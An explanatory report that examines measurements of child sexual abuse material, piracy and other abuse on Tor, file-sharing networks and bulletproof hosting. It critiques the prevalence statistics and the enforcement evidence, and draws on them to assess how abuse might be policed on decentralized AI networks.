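# Abuse and enforcement on Tor, file-sharing networks and bulletproof hosting, and what they show about decentralized AI

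## What permissionless networks are and why they are compared with decentralized AI

A permissionless network is a computer network that anyone can join, use or help run without approval from a central operator. Most online services do have a central operator. A phone company, social media platform or cloud provider can close a customer's account when the customer breaks the law or the company's rules. Nobody can remove a user from an entire permissionless network, and police who want an abusive user cut off have no company to send the order to.

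Tor conceals who is communicating with whom, and BitTorrent is used to copy files. Both are large permissionless networks with a long record of abuse and policing. Writers on cybercrime often discuss them alongside bulletproof hosting, which is server rental whose operators knowingly allow abuse and help customers withstand complaints and takedowns (the seizure or forced closure of a site, server or service). Developers are now building networks that run or train AI models with no central operator able to refuse a request, and the older cases are an obvious source of evidence about how abuse and policing might work on them.

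### Tor

Tor, short for The Onion Router, grew out of work at the US Naval Research Laboratory on communicating over networks that foreign governments control. Volunteers around the world run its servers, called relays, and a US nonprofit, the Tor Project, writes the software. *Tor is Powered by you* (arturom, 2026), a fundraising post on the nonprofit's blog, states that more than four million people use Tor at any given moment.

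Suppose someone opens a newspaper's ordinary website in Tor Browser. The browser downloads a signed list of the public relays and picks a path through them, typically three relays long. It agrees on a separate encryption key with each relay and encrypts every message once with each key. Each relay removes one layer of encryption and passes the message along. The last one, called the exit relay, opens the connection to the newspaper's server. According to the Tor Project's *A short introduction to Tor*, each relay has the addresses of only its two neighbors on the path.

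Each party therefore sees only part of the connection. The reader's internet provider can see a connection to Tor but not which sites the reader visits. The operator of the first relay sees the reader's address but not the destination, while the operator of the exit relay sees the destination but not who the reader is. If the site uses HTTPS, the standard encryption for web pages, the exit operator cannot read the traffic. Without it, the Tor Project's *HTTPS* warns, that operator can read passwords and form entries. The newspaper sees a visit from the exit relay's address and can tell that the visitor is using Tor, because the list of exit relays is public. However, an observer who can watch both ends of the connection may be able to link the reader to the newspaper by matching the traffic going in with the traffic coming out.

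In all this the newspaper's site is as exposed as any other. It has a hosting company and a domain name, and a court order can reach both. An onion service, by contrast, is a site that people can reach only through Tor and whose visitors cannot learn where its server is. The Tor Project describes the connection in stages, which come down to these:

1. The server asks a few relays to act as introduction points. It contacts them through three-relay paths of its own, so even they do not learn its location.
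2. It signs a short document listing the introduction points and uploads it to a distributed hash table, a lookup table whose parts sit on many different machines.
3. A visitor who has the site's address, from a friend or a public web page, fetches the document and checks the signature. The address is itself the site's public key, so nobody else could have produced a valid one.
4. The visitor's software picks another relay as a rendezvous point, leaves a one-time secret there, and sends the secret and the meeting place to the site through an introduction point.
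5. The server connects to the rendezvous point and presents the secret. From then on that relay passes encrypted messages back and forth.

A connection to an onion service runs through six relays, three chosen by each side, and never passes through an exit relay. Nobody has to register the service's address or buy a domain. News organizations use onion services to receive documents from whistleblowers, and vendors use them for darknet markets, which sell mostly illegal goods, usually for cryptocurrency. Police who find such a market have no server address to start from, though the Tor Project points out that older methods, such as interviewing suspects and analyzing writing style, still work.

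Tor protects its users partly by letting anyone join. In *Infrastructural power*, Collier, a criminologist who interviewed 26 members of the Tor community, explains that the anonymity comes from a crowd of users who are hard to tell apart, and that a larger, more varied crowd hides each of them better. The navy researchers wanted the public on the network for this reason. A membership check would shrink the crowd and leave a record of who was in it.

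### Peer-to-peer file sharing

In peer-to-peer file sharing, users' computers, called peers, send files directly to one another. Napster, which made the idea famous in 1999, still kept a central index of who had which song. US courts ordered the company to keep infringing songs out, and it shut the service down in 2001.

Later designs did without the central index. With BitTorrent, the person sharing a file publishes a small description that divides the file into pieces and gives a hash for each one, a short fingerprint that lets a downloader check that the piece is genuine. The downloader can get the addresses of peers who have the file from a server called a tracker, or from a distributed hash table of the same general kind as Tor's, in which each peer stores a small part of the directory. The downloader then fetches different pieces from different peers and shares the pieces already received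 while fetching the rest.

The peers therefore store the files on their own disks, not on a central server. Closing a website that lists the files makes them harder to find but doesn't delete them. A film stays available as long as the connected peers together have all its pieces.

Tor is hard to police both because it has no gatekeeper and because it conceals locations. BitTorrent also has no gatekeeper, but peers exchanging a file can see each other's internet addresses, and an investigator who joins in can record them. A decentralized AI network might also lack a gatekeeper without concealing locations.

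### Bulletproof hosting

Bulletproof hosting is a business rather than a permissionless network. Its owner chooses the customers, takes their money and could disconnect any of them at any time. Customers pay for the assurance that they won't be disconnected. To provide it, operators ignore or stall complaints, rent capacity through resellers and shell companies, move customers to new internet addresses when others block the old ones, and set up in countries whose police show little interest. They still need suppliers of data-center space, network connections and payment services. Any of these suppliers may be a choke point, meaning an intermediary that many abusers depend on and that authorities can pressure to refuse them service.

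Bulletproof hosting is therefore a useful contrast case. If bulletproof hosts survive enforcement about as well as onion services do, the lack of a gatekeeper cannot be the whole reason that abuse persists, since a gatekeeper who declines to act would serve abusers just as well. The volunteers who run Tor's exit relays also depend on tolerant commercial suppliers, though for different purposes than the customers of bulletproof hosts. Collier found that these volunteers tend to rent servers from firms that do not ban them over abuse complaints. Many also register a small company or charity as the relay's owner, so that police will send a letter instead of raiding them.

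### The comparison with AI

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and, with the right hardware, run. Decentralized inference means running a model for users on machines that many independent parties own, and decentralized training means training one model on such machines over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes decentralized training from training in which one company links several data centers and stays in charge. In a fully decentralized design, a new machine could join without any authority's approval, and other machines would check its work by cryptographic proof. No training protocol had achieved this by July 2025, though developers had made it a stated goal. According to the paper, open weights alone still leave governments a means of control, because running a large model at scale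 takes specialized chips that are mostly in data centers. A true peer-to-peer network might remove that control too, which people in the field call the "no off-switch" problem.

The argument by comparison is that older networks without gatekeepers attracted abuse and proved hard to police, so we should expect the same of AI networks without gatekeepers. Kryś and colleagues come close to this argument when they suggest that decentralized AI could spread as blockchain networks did a decade ago, "with no clear way of overseeing or regulating them".

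This kind of argument is only as strong as the link between the shared feature and the outcome. Concealment may have drawn abusers to Tor, with openness playing little part. File sharing may have been hard to stop because copying a file costs almost nothing, whereas running a large AI model costs much more. The first premise may also be overstated, since "attracted abuse" and "proved hard to police" are vague enough to describe very different records.

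Three quantities are needed to make them precise. The first is prevalence, the share of users, sites, searches or traffic that is abusive. A prevalence figure means little without its denominator. For Tor, one estimate is 6.7% of daily users. *Tor Hidden Services Are a Failed Technology, Harming Children, Dissidents and Journalists* (Levine and Lynn, 2020) cites a figure of 83% from an earlier study, but that is the share of onion-service traffic that involves child sexual abuse sites. Both could be right, because they are shares of different things. The second quantity is harm per abusive use, which has to be measured separately because a pirated song and a video of a child's abuse each count as one download. The third is the effect of enforcement, which is the abuse removed by a takedown, an arrest or pressure on a supplier, minus displacement, the abuse that moves to another site, provider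 or method.

Put together, with N for the total number of uses, p for prevalence, h for the average harm of an abusive use and e for the net effect of enforcement, the harm that remains is

H = N × p × h × (1 − e).

If police close a market that handled 100 illegal sales a week and 70 of those sales move elsewhere, e is 0.3, even if the seizure looked complete at the time. The formula is crude, because enforcement can change h as well as the number of abusive uses, for instance by scaring off casual offenders and leaving the committed ones. But it shows why we can't conclude much from a high p alone, and why a low p isn't very reassuring in a network with millions of users.

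H is also a gross figure. Marginal risk, the harm a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it, is more useful for policy, and Kryś and colleagues call for assessing decentralized AI on that basis. Tor's defenders and critics already disagree about its marginal risk. The Tor Project argues that without Tor, criminals would still have botnets, stolen phones, hacked hosting accounts and the postal system. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *CSAM distribution on Tor is not inevitable* argues that large-scale distribution of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) of the kind it tracks would be impossible without the communities that meet on onion services. Neither has measured what offenders would do if onion services disappeared.

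### Who makes the choices on Tor

Tor shows that people can still be responsible for a network with no central operator. Collier writes that online platforms usually have three ways to deal with abuse: designing the product to discourage it, moderating users, and cooperating with police. Tor's developers deliberately limited their ability to do any of these, partly on principle and partly so that the people who build and run the network would not become targets. They kept to that choice when a user asked in 2017 for relay operators to be able to block selected onion services, including racist hate sites. A core contributor sympathized with the requester's frustration, but the ticket is closed as "invalid" (alison, 2017, *Allow Tor relays to be configured to block selected hidden services*).

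Tor's list of relays comes from nine servers called directory authorities, whose details are built into the Tor software. Trusted volunteers run them, and every hour the authorities vote on which relays make up the network, as the Tor Project's *Introducing Bastet, Our New Directory Authority* explains. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker who flooded a majority of them with traffic for only five minutes could make the directory protocol fail. A majority can also remove relays. When an operator complained on a mailing list that the Tor Project was increasingly managing the network, a staff member, Georg, replied in *Recent rejection of relays* that the project does not run it, and asked whether relays that attack users should stay. He added that a majority of directory authorities had decided to reject them.

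When Tor retired an old software version in 2026, its developers set the date but needed the directory authorities' operators to enforce it. In June the developer ahf (2026) announced in *Sunsetting Tor 0.4.8* that version 0.4.8 and everything older would stop working on the network after September 1. In *PSA*, a message to relay operators, Koppen reported that 1,598 relays, with about 19% of the network's advertised bandwidth, still ran 0.4.8 in early September, two days after support for it ended. He wrote in a follow-up that unlisted entry relays on the old version had already been excluded. For ordinary relays, one more directory authority had to adopt the rule before it took effect.

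Funders have some influence over the Tor Project's work. The Tor Project's *Transparency, Openness, and Our 2023-2024 Financials* puts revenue for the year to June 2024 at about $7.3 million, of which 35% came from the US government, down from 53.5% two years earlier. Most of the rest came from corporations, foundations, individual donors and the Swedish government's aid agency. The State Department paid for work that included countering malicious relays, and the Open Technology Fund paid for getting more onion services set up. The nonprofit says it designs these projects itself, but grants still affect which ones go ahead. Donors can also be a liability. A political donation by a co-founder of Mullvad, a VPN company that funds Tor, drew complaints, and in October 2026 *A statement on the Tor Project's relationship with Mullvad* (isabela, 2026) announced that joint promotion would stop but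 technical collaboration would continue.

The volunteers have narrower powers. An exit operator can block particular websites or types of traffic, but only on their own relay. Collier found that operators treat even this as taboo. Many see themselves as neutral carriers, and European law protects them as "mere conduits" on that basis, so making moral judgments about the traffic could expose them to liability.

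The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which sent the Tor Project a series of notices about CSAM in 2024, argues that the organization has intervened whenever the network's own integrity was under threat and could do the same to protect children. The first claim is fair. *Tor Updates DoS Defenses Again as Relay Attacks Continue* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the developers issued new security fixes during an attack on the relays in November 2026. But the directory authorities vote on a list of relays, which does not include onion services. Removing one abusive site would require a blocking mechanism like the one the developers turned down in 2017, and someone to decide what goes on the blocklist.

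Levine and Lynn propose ending onion services altogether. They would keep Tor Browser, which they call an important service, and argue that dissidents could use it to publish on an ordinary server in a more permissive country. But that server would have a host and a domain name that a government could target, and onion services remove that exposure. Still, the 2026 retirement suggests that developers and authorities acting together could withdraw a feature across the whole network. Withdrawing onion services would remove the whistleblower sites as well as the markets. And because Tor's code is open, others could start a separate network with their own relays and directory authorities.

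## How much of Tor's use is abusive

Published figures for abuse on Tor run from about 1% to more than 80%, mostly because researchers measured shares of different things. Some counted people, others counted sites or searches, and the highest figure comes from counting how often any software looked up a site's address. News reports have often mistaken one of these shares for another.

The studies also differ in what they count as abuse. Most count only CSAM, while the best-known estimate of abusive users counts everyone who connects to an onion service for any reason. None estimates the combined share of Tor's users involved in CSAM, drug sales, fraud and hacking.

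### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people use Tor on the same day. Of these, 940 visit only ordinary websites, 20 each. The other 60 use only onion services. Forty of them have lawful purposes, such as leaving documents for a journalist, and make two visits each. The remaining 20 are looking for CSAM. They are persistent and the sites they want are often offline, so each makes 20 attempts to reach one. There are 50 onion services in this example, and ten of them carry CSAM.

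| What someone might count | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tor users who seek CSAM | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |
| Tor users who use onion services at all | 60 of 1,000 | 6% |
| Onion sites that carry CSAM | 10 of 50 | 20% |
| Onion-site visits that go to CSAM sites | 400 of 480 | 83% |
| All visits over Tor that go to CSAM sites | 400 of 19,280 | 2% |

Each share in the table can change without the others changing. If the same 20 people made five attempts each instead of 20, the abusive share of onion-site visits would drop from 83% to 56%, but the number of offenders and the number of sites would stay the same. If the operators of the ten abusive sites each opened a second address, the abusive share of sites, counted by address, would be 33%.

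The 2% figure is relevant to whether the typical Tor user is an abuser, and the 83% figure to what onion services mostly carry.

### Users

Jardine, Lindner and Owenson (2020), in *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network*, came closest to counting people. They used data from Tor's entry relays, where a user's internet address reveals their country, to estimate how many users were connecting to onion services, and treated that number as a stand-in for misuse. According to Inverse, they worked from a random sample of 1% of users.

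Averaged across countries and days, about 6.7% of Tor users connected to onion services. The share was 7.8% in countries that the nonprofit Freedom House rates as free, 6.7% in partly free countries and 4.8% in those rated not free.

The 6.7% is an average over country-days, which gives Liechtenstein as much weight as the United States, so it isn't quite the share of all Tor users who connect to onion services. Suppose 10% of users connect to onion services in a country with 1,000 users, and 5% do in a country with 100,000. The average of the two countries is 7.5%, but only about 5% of all the users connect to onion services. This could distort the Tor figure, because Lindner's *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?* describes a cluster of small, mostly free countries, including New Zealand and Liechtenstein, that have few Tor users and unusually high shares of them on onion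 services.

The larger objection is that treating onion-service use as a stand-in for abuse errs in both directions. It counts whistleblowers and people running Bitcoin nodes as probable abusers, and it misses anyone who uses Tor to attack an ordinary website. Lindner replies that the authors acknowledge both kinds of exception, but that one would have to be "willfully naïve" to deny that most onion-service traffic goes to content that is bad for society.

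That may well be true of the traffic. Lindner's defense relies on earlier studies of where the traffic goes, and the best known is by Owenson himself, who then published as Gareth Owen. But the paper counts users, and in the worked example a third of the people using onion services made 83% of the visits to onion sites. If a small group of persistent users makes most of the visits, most onion-service users could be harmless even though most visits are not. The 6.7% is better read as a rough upper limit on the share of users who abuse onion services than as an estimate of that share.

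Censorship alone could produce the whole gap between free and unfree countries in the share of Tor users on onion services, without onion services being any less popular in unfree countries. If a free country has 1,000 Tor users and 78 of them use onion services, the share is 7.8%. If its government then starts blocking foreign news and 625 more people install Tor to read it, the same 78 people are only 4.8% of 1,625 users. Lindner partly makes this point himself when he explains the pattern by saying that people under repressive governments mostly use Tor to reach the ordinary web. The data support his conclusion that the benefits of Tor go disproportionately to those people, but don't show that citizens of free countries are more inclined to misuse it.

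### Sites

Nurmi, Paju and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users*, gathered text from 176,683 onion addresses between 2018 and 2023, using crawlers that followed links from one onion site to the next. Their main finding is that one fifth of the sites shared CSAM. They ran automated text detection on a random sample of 10,000 addresses for each year and read the text of another 1,000 sites themselves, so they did not classify all 176,683.

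The share they found by reading was 9.0% in 2018, 10.8% in 2019, 19.0% in 2020, 27.2% in 2021, 19.5% in 2022 and 22.1% in January 2023. "One fifth" fairly describes the later years but is about double the share in the first two. Tampere University, the lead author's institution, attaches the one-in-five figure to 2023 alone in its press release, *Users actively seek and share child sexual abuse material on Tor* (2024). The study's estimates for 2023 ranged from 16.2% to 23.8% across all its methods.

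One of their tests shows how much the result depends on what counts as a site. They searched the text of 10,000 addresses that were online in December 2022 for 11 explicit phrases and found matches at 2,642 of them, or 26%. But many operators run the same site at several addresses. After merging duplicates, they had 2,142 distinct sites, and 306 of those, or 14%, matched. They then read samples to estimate the errors. Twenty of the 306 matches were wrong, and about 6% of the unmatched sites, some 110, had CSAM that the phrases had missed. Adding those 110 to the 286 correct matches gives 396 sites, or the 18.5% they report, and more than a quarter of those sites are ones the search did not find.

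For legal and ethical reasons, nobody on the team opened any images or videos. A fraudulent site that advertises material it doesn't have would therefore count as abusive, as would a directory that only links to such sites. The phrase search would miss sites that use coded language.

The crawl has its own bias because it can only find sites that other sites link to. It is more likely to find a vendor who wants to attract strangers than a group of dissidents who may share their address with only ten people. In *Evaluating Onion Address Collection Methods*, Höller and Mayrhofer (2025) collected 48,745 addresses using the crawler from Ahmia, Nurmi's search engine for onion sites. About 24% were on the list of addresses that Ahmia refuses to show, in line with Nurmi's result. But the crawled addresses accounted for only 26% of the successful lookups that their own relays recorded in 2024, so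 most use of onion services went to addresses the crawler had not found.

Owen and Savage (2015) found a much lower share in *The Tor Dark Net*, with abuse sites making up only 2% of the total. Growth over a decade can't be the main explanation for this tenfold difference, because Nurmi and colleagues cite a 2013 analysis that found CSAM on 17.6% of 1,171 onion sites. Owen and Savage got their addresses from Tor's own directory, which includes sites that nobody links to. They also classed a site as abusive only if its title pointed to sexual abuse, and put doubtful cases under legal pornography.

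Moore and Rid surveyed onion sites in 2016, found 5,205, and concluded that criminal uses were the most common. A reader commenting on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security (2016), pointed to a more basic weakness in counting sites: the researchers had no idea how many visitors any of the sites had, and one criminal might run many of them to spread the risk. Commercial sellers have an obvious reason to do that. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds CSAM and gets it removed, found 531 dark web addresses distributing such material in 2024 and judged 437 of them to be commercial (IWF, *Commercial dark web URLs*).

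### Visits

The highest figure also comes from Owen and Savage. For six months they ran 40 of the roughly 3,000 relays that held the directory of onion services, and recorded which addresses people looked up through their relays and how often. Each service's entry moved to a new place in the directory every day, so over the six months they saw about 80,000 addresses. Toward the end they downloaded text from the sites that were still running and sorted the sites by hand.

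Abuse sites made up 2% of the sites but received more than 80% of the lookups. One of them averaged 168,152 lookups a day on the days the relays recorded it, compared with 8,067 for Silk Road, the best-known drug market.

The 80% is a share of lookups for websites that Owen and Savage could download and classify. The busiest addresses in their data belonged to malware control servers, not websites. The servers no longer existed, but infected computers were still trying to reach them, and one address drew 679,470 lookups a day, four times as many as the abuse site. If Owen and Savage had divided by all the lookups they saw, the share would probably have been far lower.

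When Owen presented the results in December 2014, the Tor Project responded with a statement by its co-founder Roger Dingledine, titled *Tor: 80 percent of ??? percent of 1-2 percent abusive*. Dingledine pointed out that onion services made up only 1.5% of Tor's traffic. His main criticism was that most of the sites had vanished before Owen sorted them, so their lookups had dropped out of the calculation. The result could therefore mean either that many people were visiting abuse sites or that those sites lasted longer than others.

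Owen and Savage explain in the paper that they waited because sorting sites throughout the six months would have given too much weight to short-lived sites that were never online together. That is a good reason if the aim is a snapshot of which sites exist, but it doesn't answer Dingledine's objection, because a share of six months' lookups should include lookups for sites that went offline in the second month.

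Dingledine's statement did not mention automated visits, but readers raised them in the comments. Fabio Pietrosanti, who helped run a web gateway to onion sites, argued there that the lookups came largely from child protection agencies. He assumed that some 25 countries each had an agency crawling the abuse sites around the clock. For 25 agencies to produce 168,152 lookups a day for one site, each would have to look it up about every 13 seconds. But Tor's software keeps a site's document until the user restarts the software, so an ordinary crawler would make about one lookup a day. Another reader asked why police would crawl abuse sites so much more than drug markets, and got no good answer. Owen and Savage concluded that police could account for only a small part of the total.

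Smithsonian Magazine's *Pedophiles Seem to Make Up a Huge Chunk of Anonymized Web Traffic* quotes a stronger objection from Nick Mathewson, another of Tor's founders. A person who visits many different onion services, especially unreliable ones, triggers more lookups than someone who returns to a single stable site. A small number of people could therefore produce a large share of lookups. The 20 persistent users in the worked example do this, and Owen and Savage's data does not rule it out.

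Owen cautioned at the time, in ITPro's *Majority of hidden Tor site requests lead to child abuse images*, that nobody knew what proportion of the requests came from people. The same article nonetheless reported the result as a share of "traffic", and a Tor developer complained in the comments under Dingledine's statement that some people were already repeating it as a share of all Tor traffic. Years later Owen himself, by then named Owenson, told Homeland Security Today that 80% of the visits in a single day had gone to child abuse sites.

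Nobody can now repeat the study in the same form, because Tor retired the old type of onion address in 2021 and the documents in the directory no longer reveal which address they belong to. Höller and Mayrhofer partly got around this. They collected 482,614 addresses from public sources, calculated the disguised key each would have shown in the directory on each day of 2024, and compared these keys with the records of 50 relays they ran. About 70% of the 704 million lookups had failed. They matched 66% of the successful ones to a known address.

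The researchers did not sort the addresses by content, but two groups look lawful. Machines that run Bitcoin and other cryptocurrency networks accounted for almost 13% of successful lookups. Another 12% went to 489 addresses whose operators had obtained public security certificates, which someone hiding from the police would be unlikely to do. The researchers therefore suggest that almost 25% of onion-service use is not illegal, though they say the argument needs more work. This doesn't contradict the 80%, because Owen and Savage counted only websites, but it does show that lawful use of onion services is not negligible. Addresses linked to ransomware gangs, of which there were 1,344, accounted for 2% of successful lookups.

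### Searches

Nurmi and colleagues also studied what people searched for on Ahmia, which Nurmi operates. They analyzed every query from February 2018 to February 2023, almost 239 million in total. Explicit requests for CSAM made up 6.7% of the queries, which matches the figure from Jardine and colleagues only by coincidence. They then grouped consecutive searches less than five minutes apart into sessions. Of the 110 million sessions, 11.1% included at least one explicit request for CSAM.

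Both figures come from the same searches. The average session had about two queries, and one explicit query was enough to mark the whole session. Neither figure is a share of people, because Ahmia doesn't track individuals, and someone who searched every evening for a month would start at least 30 sessions.

It's hard to know whether the 11.1% is too high or too low. The team counted only unmistakable requests, but 32.5% of the sessions contained sexual phrases, and many of those were ambiguous. Ahmia also removes CSAM from its results, so experienced offenders had little reason to use it. When the team tested the 26 most popular Tor search engines in March 2023, 21 returned CSAM. On the other hand, a person who already has the address of a newspaper's onion service doesn't need a search engine, and most Tor users never visit an onion site. The figure describes people searching for onion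 sites and shouldn't be applied to Tor users in general.

The little evidence on the harm linked to such searches is disturbing. Nurmi and colleagues cite an earlier survey of people who had searched for CSAM on Tor, in which 647 of 1,546 respondents (42%) said they had tried to contact children online after viewing it. The respondents chose to take part and nobody could check their answers, so this share may not hold for searchers in general.

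### Ordinary websites reached through Tor

Most of Tor's traffic goes to ordinary websites, and the only direct measurement of abuse in that traffic also concerns CSAM. The child safety research institute Childlight (2025) examined requests for web pages that had been blocked for containing CSAM. Less than 1% of these requests came through Tor. Germany had the most such requests over Tor, and they made up about 1% of all German Tor activity in the data.

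The first figure is the share of CSAM requests that used Tor, and the second is the share of Tor requests that sought CSAM. Both are based on limited data. Childlight's *Searchlight 2025 Study H Technical Notes* (2025) describes two days of records from one provider of DNS, the system that turns website names into internet addresses. Onion sites don't use DNS, so the records leave out the part of Tor where CSAM is most common. The provider would also see the exit relay's address instead of the user's, so "Germany" probably means relays in Germany, wherever their users were.

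Tor has a larger role in offenders' accounts. MLex's *Search engines, porn sites central to CSAM access, UK study finds* (2026) summarizes research for Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that analyzed more than 20,000 survey responses. Perpetrators reported using the open web and the dark web to a similar extent. This is compatible with Childlight's result, because Childlight counted requests while the survey asked about people, who can use both.

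None of these studies measured attacks that leave Tor through its exit relays, such as password guessing or scanning for security flaws. A proper comparison would measure the share of malicious requests that a set of websites receives from exit relays, and the share among requests from everywhere else. Counting the exit relays on blocklists can't replace this comparison, because many people share each relay's address. One person guessing passwords can get the address listed, which makes everyone else using that relay look like an attacker. Abuse complaints to exit operators don't show the malicious share either, because nobody complains about ordinary traffic.

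### The warning trial on Ahmia

The most recent figure comes from a trial that the Finnish nonprofit Protect Children ran on Ahmia in 2025. Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) reports that about 16% of searches were blocked over 140 days. The research paper behind it, *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* by Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026), puts the exact count at 3,105,800 of 19,611,744 searches (15.84%).

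The difference between this 15.84% and the 6.7% of queries in the earlier study isn't evidence of a steep rise in abusive searches, because the 15.84% is the share of searches that matched a longer list of blocked terms. In November 2023 Ahmia began to block all sexual searches, including ones that would be unremarkable elsewhere, on the grounds that on Tor they so often come from people seeking CSAM. By 2025 its list had 1,281 terms. Some of the people whose searches matched it were presumably looking for legal pornography.

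Ahmia had already been blocking banned search terms for years, showing anyone who entered one a page that offered help in place of results. The researchers tested whether the wording of that page matters. They left the old page up for the first 70 days. For the next 70, they used a redesigned page with a link to ReDirection, an anonymous self-help program, and rotated nine messages from day to day. One message was neutral. The others stressed the law, the harm to children, the reader's ability to change or the reader's own distress, each in a positive and a negative version. On every tenth day of that period, the site instead chose a message at random for each search.

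Clicks on the help links rose from 8.73% of warnings before the change to 15.67% after it. The random days are the best evidence that wording contributed, because anything else that happened on those days affected all nine messages equally. The neutral message got clicks on 12.17% of its showings, and every other message did better. The negative version of the harm message, which told readers that searching for and viewing the images adds to the harm done to children, was the most effective, raising the odds of a click by 76% over the neutral text. But even the neutral message did much better than the old page, so a good part of the improvement probably came from the simpler layout, as the authors acknowledge.

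The researchers detected no reduction in searching from the new warnings. The paper's totals work out at 15.83% of searches blocked in the first 70 days and 15.84% in the second 70. But their statistical model, which accounts for trends and days of the week, is compatible with anything from a fall of about 25% to a rise of about 13% in the odds that a search would trigger a warning. The study compared two kinds of warning, so it doesn't measure how many people would search if Ahmia had no warnings.

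The 386,497 clicks are a modest outcome. Many could be by the same people, since Ahmia keeps no record of individuals, and the paper has no data on whether anyone who clicked went on to use the self-help program. Protect Children also surveyed more than 6,000 people who were seeking CSAM. Of those who remembered seeing a warning, 17% said they had clicked for help or information, and three in four said they had reflected on their behavior or changed it. The three-in-four figure combines people who felt a moment's unease with people who gave up for good, and it is self-reported by people who were still searching when they took the survey.

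Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggest that Ahmia may have had few CSAM searches left to deter. They cite figures showing that these searches fell by 57.7% between 2017 and 2024, while the site's total search volume doubled. Ahmia's filtering and warnings may well have caused the fall. But some people searching for CSAM may have moved to one of the many Tor search engines that still returned it, and Ahmia's records could not show this.

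## How much of file sharing is abusive

Nearly everything on offer on BitTorrent around 2010 infringed copyright, while only about 0.2% of searches on eDonkey, another large file-sharing network of the time, were for CSAM. Researchers estimated infringement by sampling files and judging whether each was lawful to share. They measured CSAM either by analyzing searches or by using police software that logs the computers offering known CSAM files.

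### Copyright infringement

Sahi's *Census of Files Available via BitTorrent*, a Princeton student project, examined 1,021 files drawn at random from BitTorrent's distributed hash table. Sahi counted a file as probably lawful if it seemed to be in the public domain, free through legitimate channels or made by a user. Ten files qualified, about 1% of the sample, including two versions of the Linux operating system. None of the 476 films and television shows did. Sahi could not identify the type of content in 14% of the files, and if all of those were lawful, the infringing share would be about 85%.

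Every file had the same chance of selection, so one that nobody had ever downloaded counted as much as a hit film. In *An Estimate of Infringing Use of the Internet*, Envisional (2011) looked at popular files instead. NBC Universal, which had an interest in the result, paid for the work. Envisional started from the 2.72 million torrents (BitTorrent's file descriptions) on PublicBT, then the largest tracker, on one day in December 2010. Its staff identified almost all of the 10,000 torrents with the most active downloaders, often by watching part of the video.

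Pirated films, television, games, software, music and books made up 63.7% of the 10,000 torrents Envisional examined, and pornography made up another 35.8%. Envisional did not try to establish who owned the pornography. The infringing share is about two-thirds if pornography is included in the total but not counted as infringing, and over 99% if it is excluded. Only one torrent was clearly lawful, a list of internet addresses for blocking spam and monitoring.

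The infringing share also depends on whether a study counts files of uncertain status. A lawyer's blog post, *Study shows 97% of torrents relate to infringing copyright content* (Sookman, 2010), reports that the Internet Commerce Security Laboratory confirmed 89% of the torrents in a sample as infringing and 0.3% as lawful. Excluding the torrents whose status the lab did not determine raises the infringing share to 99.7%.

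The answer also depends on whether one counts torrents, computers, downloads or bytes. In Envisional's data, pirated material other than pornography accounted for about 64% of connections from computers still downloading, but 91% of those from computers offering a complete copy. People who downloaded pornography were apparently less likely to keep sharing it afterward.

In *Quantifying Global Transfers of Copyrighted Content using BitTorrent* (2011), Mateus and Peha used 106 days of data from the most popular public tracker to estimate how many copies people transferred. Songs were in only 4.5% of swarms, the groups of computers sharing a torrent, but made up 20.4% of transfers. Films were in 38.7% of swarms and made up 26.1% of transfers. Because films are much larger files, they accounted for about 240 times as much data as songs, if a song takes up 5 megabytes and a film 938, the average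 in Envisional's data.

Envisional nonetheless used the pirated share of torrents, 63.7%, as the pirated share of BitTorrent traffic, and concluded that piracy on BitTorrent made up 11.4% of all internet traffic. This estimate is valid only if pirated and pornographic torrents transfer the same amount of data on average.

Lawful sharing was rare by any of these measures. Mateus and Peha found that only 0.55% of transfers were of files listed on websites that specialize in lawful content. The true lawful share could be higher because, as a reader commented under Sahi's post, software projects often run their own trackers. The reader added up about 1.4 million BitTorrent downloads of four releases of Fedora, a version of Linux. But that total is less than 0.4% of the transfers in a single day, which Mateus and Peha estimated at 380 million or more.

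Mateus and Peha estimated that people transferred 10.7 songs over BitTorrent for every song sold, but the loss to musicians depends on how many of those people would otherwise have bought the songs.

The infringing share may have changed since 2011. Seidenberger, Pursell and Maiti (2025), in *MagnetDB*, recorded 28.6 million torrents that their crawler discovered between December 2018 and September 2024, but did not estimate how many infringed copyright. They matched 1.8% of the video files to titles in the film database IMDb. They set a strict threshold to avoid false matches, and about a third of the videos had at least a possible match, so the 1.8% figure is not the pirated share.

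### Searches for CSAM

Latapy, Magnien and Fournier, in *Quantification of Paedophile Activity in a Large P2P System*, analyzed two sets of searches that eDonkey servers received: 127 million over ten weeks in 2007, and 106 million over 15 weeks in 2009. An automatic filter marked about 0.15% of each set as seeking CSAM. Earlier tests had shown that 1.13% of the searches it marked were innocent and that it missed 24.9% of the real ones. The corrected share is therefore

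0.15% × (1 − 0.0113) / (1 − 0.249) ≈ 0.2%.

The abusive share on eDonkey is about one-thirtieth of the 6.7% that Nurmi and colleagues found on Ahmia, the search engine for onion sites. The two teams used different methods, but that probably doesn't fully explain such a wide gap. Most people on eDonkey were looking for films and music.

### Computers offering CSAM

Police use software that searches these open networks to find out who has the files, not just who wants them. In *Measurement and Analysis of Child Pornography Trafficking on P2P Networks*, Hurley, Prusty and colleagues (2013) analyzed records from RoundUp, a set of tools they had built for investigators. Officers first compile a list of files they have inspected, with a hash for each. RoundUp then searches the network as any user could and finds computers that offer a listed file. It records the date and time, the file's hash,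 the computer's internet address and approximate location, and an identifier that the file-sharing program keeps between sessions. On Gnutella, another file-sharing network, investigators could often see everything else the computer was sharing too.

Between October 2010 and September 2011, investigators logged 775,941 installations on Gnutella and 1,895,804 on eMule, a program for the eDonkey network, that offered at least one file from a list of about 384,000. The list covered a small part of the material known to exist, so investigators did not count anyone who shared only unlisted files. It also included stories and other material that police associate with the crime, so not every listed file was an image of abuse.

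Changing one bit of a file changes its hash, so RoundUp would not have logged the altered file. The data therefore cannot support Hurley and colleagues' remark that none of the 1.8 million eMule installations had changed a single bit of a file to avoid detection.

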